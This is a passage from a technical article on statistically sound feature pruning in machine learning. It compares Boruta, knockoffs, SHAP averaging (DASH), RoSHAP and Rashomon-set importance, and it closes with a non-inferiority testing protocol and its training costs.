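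Faletto and Bien group correlated features into clusters and count the runs that select at least one member of each cluster. If every run selects at least one of ten correlated thermometers, the thermometer cluster scores 100 per cent. They then replace each selected cluster with a weighted average of its members, which reduces measurement error. However, this doesn't help someone who prunes to save on measurement costs, because the average still needs readings from all ten thermometers.

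### Boruta and knockoffs

*Boruta* adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the table so that it can compare the real features with columns that are useless by construction. It trains a random forest, records a hit for each real feature that scores higher than the best shuffled copy, and repeats the process with new copies. According to *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016), Boruta confirms a feature if its share of hits is significantly above one half, rejects it if the share is significantly below, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

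*Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013) gives the default significance level as 0.01. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of features. With 30 features, the corrected level is 0.00033. A fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 20 with probability 0.0002, so after 20 rounds, 18 or more hits would confirm a feature and two or fewer would reject it.

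A rejected feature may still be useful, because winning half the rounds is a demanding standard. A useless feature compared with 30 shuffled copies should win about one round in 31. A feature that wins 20 per cent of the rounds does six times better than that, yet Boruta will reject it if the rounds continue long enough. The rounds also reuse the same rows, so repeating them averages out the randomness from shuffling and training but not from sampling. A useless feature that happens to predict the outcome in those rows can win repeatedly.

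Boruta usually keeps redundant features, so *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) chose it to find every indicator that carries a signal. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) reports that Boruta confirmed every variable in a real dataset, and notes that it doesn't control errors about whether a feature adds information beyond what the others provide. Boruta is therefore a cautious first screen, but a poor way to find redundant features.

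*Knockoffs* help test whether a feature adds information that the other features lack. A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but is made without using the outcome. The practitioner trains a model on both sets of columns and subtracts each knockoff's score from its original's. If a feature adds nothing to the others, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 features have a difference above some cut-off *t* and one has a difference below −*t*, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 1)/20, or 10 per cent. The practitioner picks the lowest *t* that keeps this share within a chosen limit.

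The knockoff guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of all the features, or estimating it well. It also covers only the features that are kept. Like LOCO, a knockoff procedure can discard all ten identical thermometers, and doing so doesn't violate its guarantee.

With either method, as with the significance rule in shap-select, a feature with a real effect may go unselected because there is too little data. If a test detects that effect only 30 per cent of the time, a practitioner who deletes every unselected feature will delete this one 70 per cent of the time.

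### Averaging over many models

If a ranking changes whenever the model is retrained, an obvious remedy is to average the importance scores from many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads call their version *DASH*, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The full procedure trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and limits each tree to 10 to 50 per cent of the features. It discards models that predict clearly worse than the best one, then selects up to 30 of the rest that use the features in different ways and averages their SHAP values.

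Most of the benefit comes from training the models independently. Caraker and colleagues measured the average Spearman correlation between repeated rankings. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, it was 0.958 for the best single model and 0.977 for both DASH and a plain average over 30 seeds. On the breast-cancer data, DASH did better than plain averaging, at 0.925 compared with 0.862, and the best single model reached 0.376.

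The hardest pair to rank in those data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, required averaging over far more models. Caraker and colleagues measured how often the pair's order flipped when they averaged different numbers of models from a pool of 50.

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero may be an artefact of the sampling. If the researchers drew each group without replacement, a pool of 50 models contains only one group of 50, so every draw gives the same average. Two groups of 25 from the same pool would also share about half their models, which would make the 29.8 per cent too low.

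Their own formula supports a less optimistic reading. The gap between the two scores is about 0.15 times its standard deviation across models, and averaging *M* models divides that standard deviation by √*M*. With 50 models, the less common order should still appear about 14 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 120 models. The researchers' general advice to average at least 25 models suits pairs with a larger gap. With 25 models, they found flip rates of 3 per cent or less for pairs whose gap was at least 0.35 standard deviations.

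A practitioner who can't train 120 models can report two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between the features by its standard error across models and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. For perimeter and area with 25 models, the result is about 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so they count as tied. They suggest starting with five models and adding more only for pairs that remain unclear. With five models, though, many pairs will look tied just because the estimates are rough.

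A tie within a correlated group suggests that the features are interchangeable in the ranking, but it doesn't show which one to delete, or whether to delete any. Floor area and the number of rooms could easily tie in the heating example, where deleting one did little harm and deleting both did a lot. Two unrelated features can also have equal scores, and then neither can replace the other. Caraker and colleagues group features that correlate above 0.5, but at a correlation of 0.5 one feature explains only a quarter of the other's variance.

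Averaging over seeds also leaves variation between data samples in place. In an experiment that crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds, DASH reduced the model seed's share of the variance in the scores from 41 to 16 per cent. The data's share rose from 38 to 74 per cent because the variance due to the data fell much less than the variance due to the seed.

### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, resample the data instead. They draw bootstrap samples, refit the model on each and add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the rows left out of that sample. If $U_j$ is this total for feature *j*, the new score is

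$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all runs. The score is high for features that models use often, strongly and consistently.

Xiang and colleagues simulated a dataset with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of them useful. RoSHAP with 1,000 bootstrap runs ranked eight of the ten in the top 12 and the other two 53rd and 85th. With ten runs, it also ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest useful feature was 317th. A single SHAP ranking placed five in the top 12 and gave the strongest feature a score of zero. The improvement may come from the resampling rather than RoSHAP's formula, because they didn't compare RoSHAP with a plain average of SHAP scores over the same runs.

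The formula can rank correlated features too low. Suppose a feature has two copies, and in each run one copy has a total of 1 and the other has 0, with each copy active in half the runs. Each scores 0.5 × 1²/0.5 = 1. A feature with a steady total of only 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.005 scores 0.1²/0.005 = 2, so it ranks above both copies. Keeping only the top feature would delete a signal that every model used and keep one a tenth as strong.

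On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes, models trained on the features chosen by RoSHAP, SHAP and three other scores performed about equally well because many of the 166 features had similar importance. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in training to future work. A practitioner can account for variation from both the data and training by changing the rows and the seed in every run.

### Importance across all good models

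*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) covers the whole Rashomon set and also allows for sampling error, since the set itself changes from one sample to the next. The method draws *B* bootstrap samples, finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ for each and computes the importance of feature *j* in every model. It then averages the share of models in which the importance is at most *k*:

$$F_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

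If $F_j(0.01)$ is 0.95, the feature has an importance of 0.01 or less in 95 per cent of the good models in an average sample. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the result as much more stable than the importance from one model. The method works with almost any importance score.

This is better evidence for deletion than a low score in one model. But like model class reliance, it treats features one at a time, so it can't show whether floor area and the number of rooms can both be removed. The method also can't be used for most large models, because listing the Rashomon set is too difficult.

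A feature's importance can also depend on variables that nobody recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to this case. In credit data, the share of an applicant's accounts with a balance looked important when it was the model's only feature, but the interval for its importance included zero once the model had more features.

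Suppose a lender never recorded savings, and the other features predict default differently for people with high and low savings. Each savings level then has its own best model. Donnelly and colleagues assume that each of these models, applied to everyone, would have a loss of at most ε, a limit the user sets. If so, the range of a feature's importance across all models with a loss up to ε includes its importance in each savings level's best model.

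With limited data the threshold has to be higher. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the set has up to a million models, the extra allowance for 95 per cent confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(10^6/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.03 with 10,000 rows and 0.09 with 1,000. The method adds a further allowance for any penalty on complex models. These allowances can make the range so wide that it includes both zero and large values.

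The user can't tell from the data whether their limit is right. The method also estimates a feature's importance in an ideal model that includes the missing variables, which the pruned model will still lack. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to stop collecting a feature permanently than for predicting the loss after retraining.

### Removing correlated features as groups

Correlated features, such as readings from several thermometers, can divide selections or importance scores between them. They cause less trouble if the practitioner treats them as one unit. The simplest way is to group features whose absolute correlation exceeds a limit, then rank the groups. *Auditing automated research assessment* does something similar with Boruta, shuffling whole blocks of columns together so that each block keeps its internal correlations.

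Deleting a whole low-ranked group removes the signal its members share, while deleting all but one member removes only redundant copies of it, so the two deletions need separate tests. The ranking within a group is often arbitrary, so the member to keep can be the one that is cheapest to measure or least likely to fail.

Pairwise correlations can miss weak proxies, as in REFRESH, so feature groups based on them only suggest candidates for deletion. Retraining the model is necessary to determine whether a deletion is acceptable.

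### Testing the deletion directly

Retraining without the whole list of candidate features gives a clear result only if the practitioner decides, before seeing any results, how much performance loss is tolerable. The list passes only if the confidence interval for the loss stays below that limit. Medical researchers use this method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

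Suppose a clinic wants to drop eight blood tests from a model and would accept a fall in AUC of up to 0.010. It randomly splits the data 20 times into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. In each split, it trains the models with and without these tests using five seeds each, and averages over the seeds. The average fall in AUC is 0.003, and the standard deviation between splits is 0.006.

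The usual standard error, 0.006/√20 = 0.0013, would be too small because the splits share most of their rows. A common correction by Nadeau and Bengio adds the ratio of test rows to training rows:

$$\text{SE}=0.006\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}}=0.0033.$$

With 20 splits, a 90 per cent interval extends 1.73 standard errors to each side, from −0.003 to 0.009. Its upper end is below the limit of 0.010, so the list passes. A list whose true loss equals the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The correction is approximate but much safer than treating the splits as independent.

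The table compares this result with two other clinics that use the same limit and the same number of splits.

| Clinic | Average loss | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium dataset | 0.003 | 0.006 | −0.003 to 0.009 | No | Yes |
| Small dataset | 0.008 | 0.020 | −0.011 to 0.027 | No | No |
| Large dataset | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.003 | Yes | Yes |

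A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough to justify removing a feature. The small clinic's data are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss almost three times the limit. If practitioners delete features whenever the difference is not significant, deletion will be easiest to justify when they have the least data. At the large clinic, by contrast, the loss is almost certainly real but too small to matter.

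The limit also has to be strict enough to exclude worse methods. Caraker and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare DASH with plain seed averaging on how well each ranking matched the known importance. They calculated their limit, about 0.049, from the methods' own scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the best single model scored only 0.010 below DASH, and the single large model that they criticise scored 0.020 below. Both gaps are well within the limit, so the test could hardly have separated DASH from methods that the paper considers worse. They also make the same mistake as the small clinic by treating non-significant differences on the simulated data as strong evidence of equivalence.

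Testing many lists raises the chance of accepting a bad one. If ten lists each have a true loss exactly at the limit, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Fixing the order of the lists in advance, from the smallest deletion to the largest, and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk of accepting a bad list at 5 per cent. Each list must be compared with the original full model. If each round were compared with the previous one instead, five rounds that each allow a loss of 0.010 could add up to a loss of 0.050.

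### A protocol and what it costs

These steps can be combined in the following order. The costs count how many times a model has to be trained.

1. **Set the terms.** Write down the reason for pruning and the tolerable loss, including a limit for any small group that matters. Divide the rows into one part for choosing the deletions and another for testing them. This needs no training.
2. **Form groups.** Using only the first part, group the correlated features and add any groups known from the subject, such as several readings of the same quantity. This needs no training either.
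3. **Rank the groups.** Train five models, each with a new seed and a new sample of rows, and average their scores. Increase this to 25 if groups near the cut-off are still hard to separate. If they remain tied, leave the decision to the test.
4. **Screen very wide tables.** With hundreds of features, run stability selection on the groups and set aside those that fewer than 30 per cent of the runs selected. The 100 runs on half the rows cost about as much as 50 full trainings if training time is proportional to the number of rows. Boruta is an alternative, but each round starts with twice as many columns.
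5. **Draw up the lists.** Start with spare copies, then add whole groups. Recalculating SHAP on scrambled columns can reveal a dependence that the ordinary score hides. It needs no training, but it does need many predictions.
6. **Test the lists.** On the second part of the rows, compare each list with the full model over 20 splits and five seeds, tuning the two models separately. The first list takes 200 trainings and each further one 100, because the full model's results can be reused.
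7. **Check what remains.** Test whether the remaining features can predict the deleted ones, if the aim was to remove the model's dependence on them, and compare errors across groups of people. This takes about one extra training per deleted feature.

With 25 models for the ranking and two lists to test, the protocol requires 325 training runs before the final checks. At one minute per run, that is about five and a half hours. If the table is too small to divide in two, nested cross-validation can repeat the whole selection inside each split, but 20 splits with 25 ranking models each would add 500 runs.

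For a model that takes a day to train, even 325 trainings are impractical. Five splits with one seed need only ten trainings per list, but the interval becomes about 50 per cent wider, and wider still if the seed has a large effect. The clinic with the medium dataset would then get an upper limit of 0.012 instead of 0.009, and its list would fail. The clinic could keep the blood tests, pay for more training or decide before the next study that a larger loss is acceptable. With 80 per cent of the rows in training, the corrected standard error can't fall below half the standard deviation between splits, however many splits the clinic uses, so narrowing the interval past that limit would require more patients.
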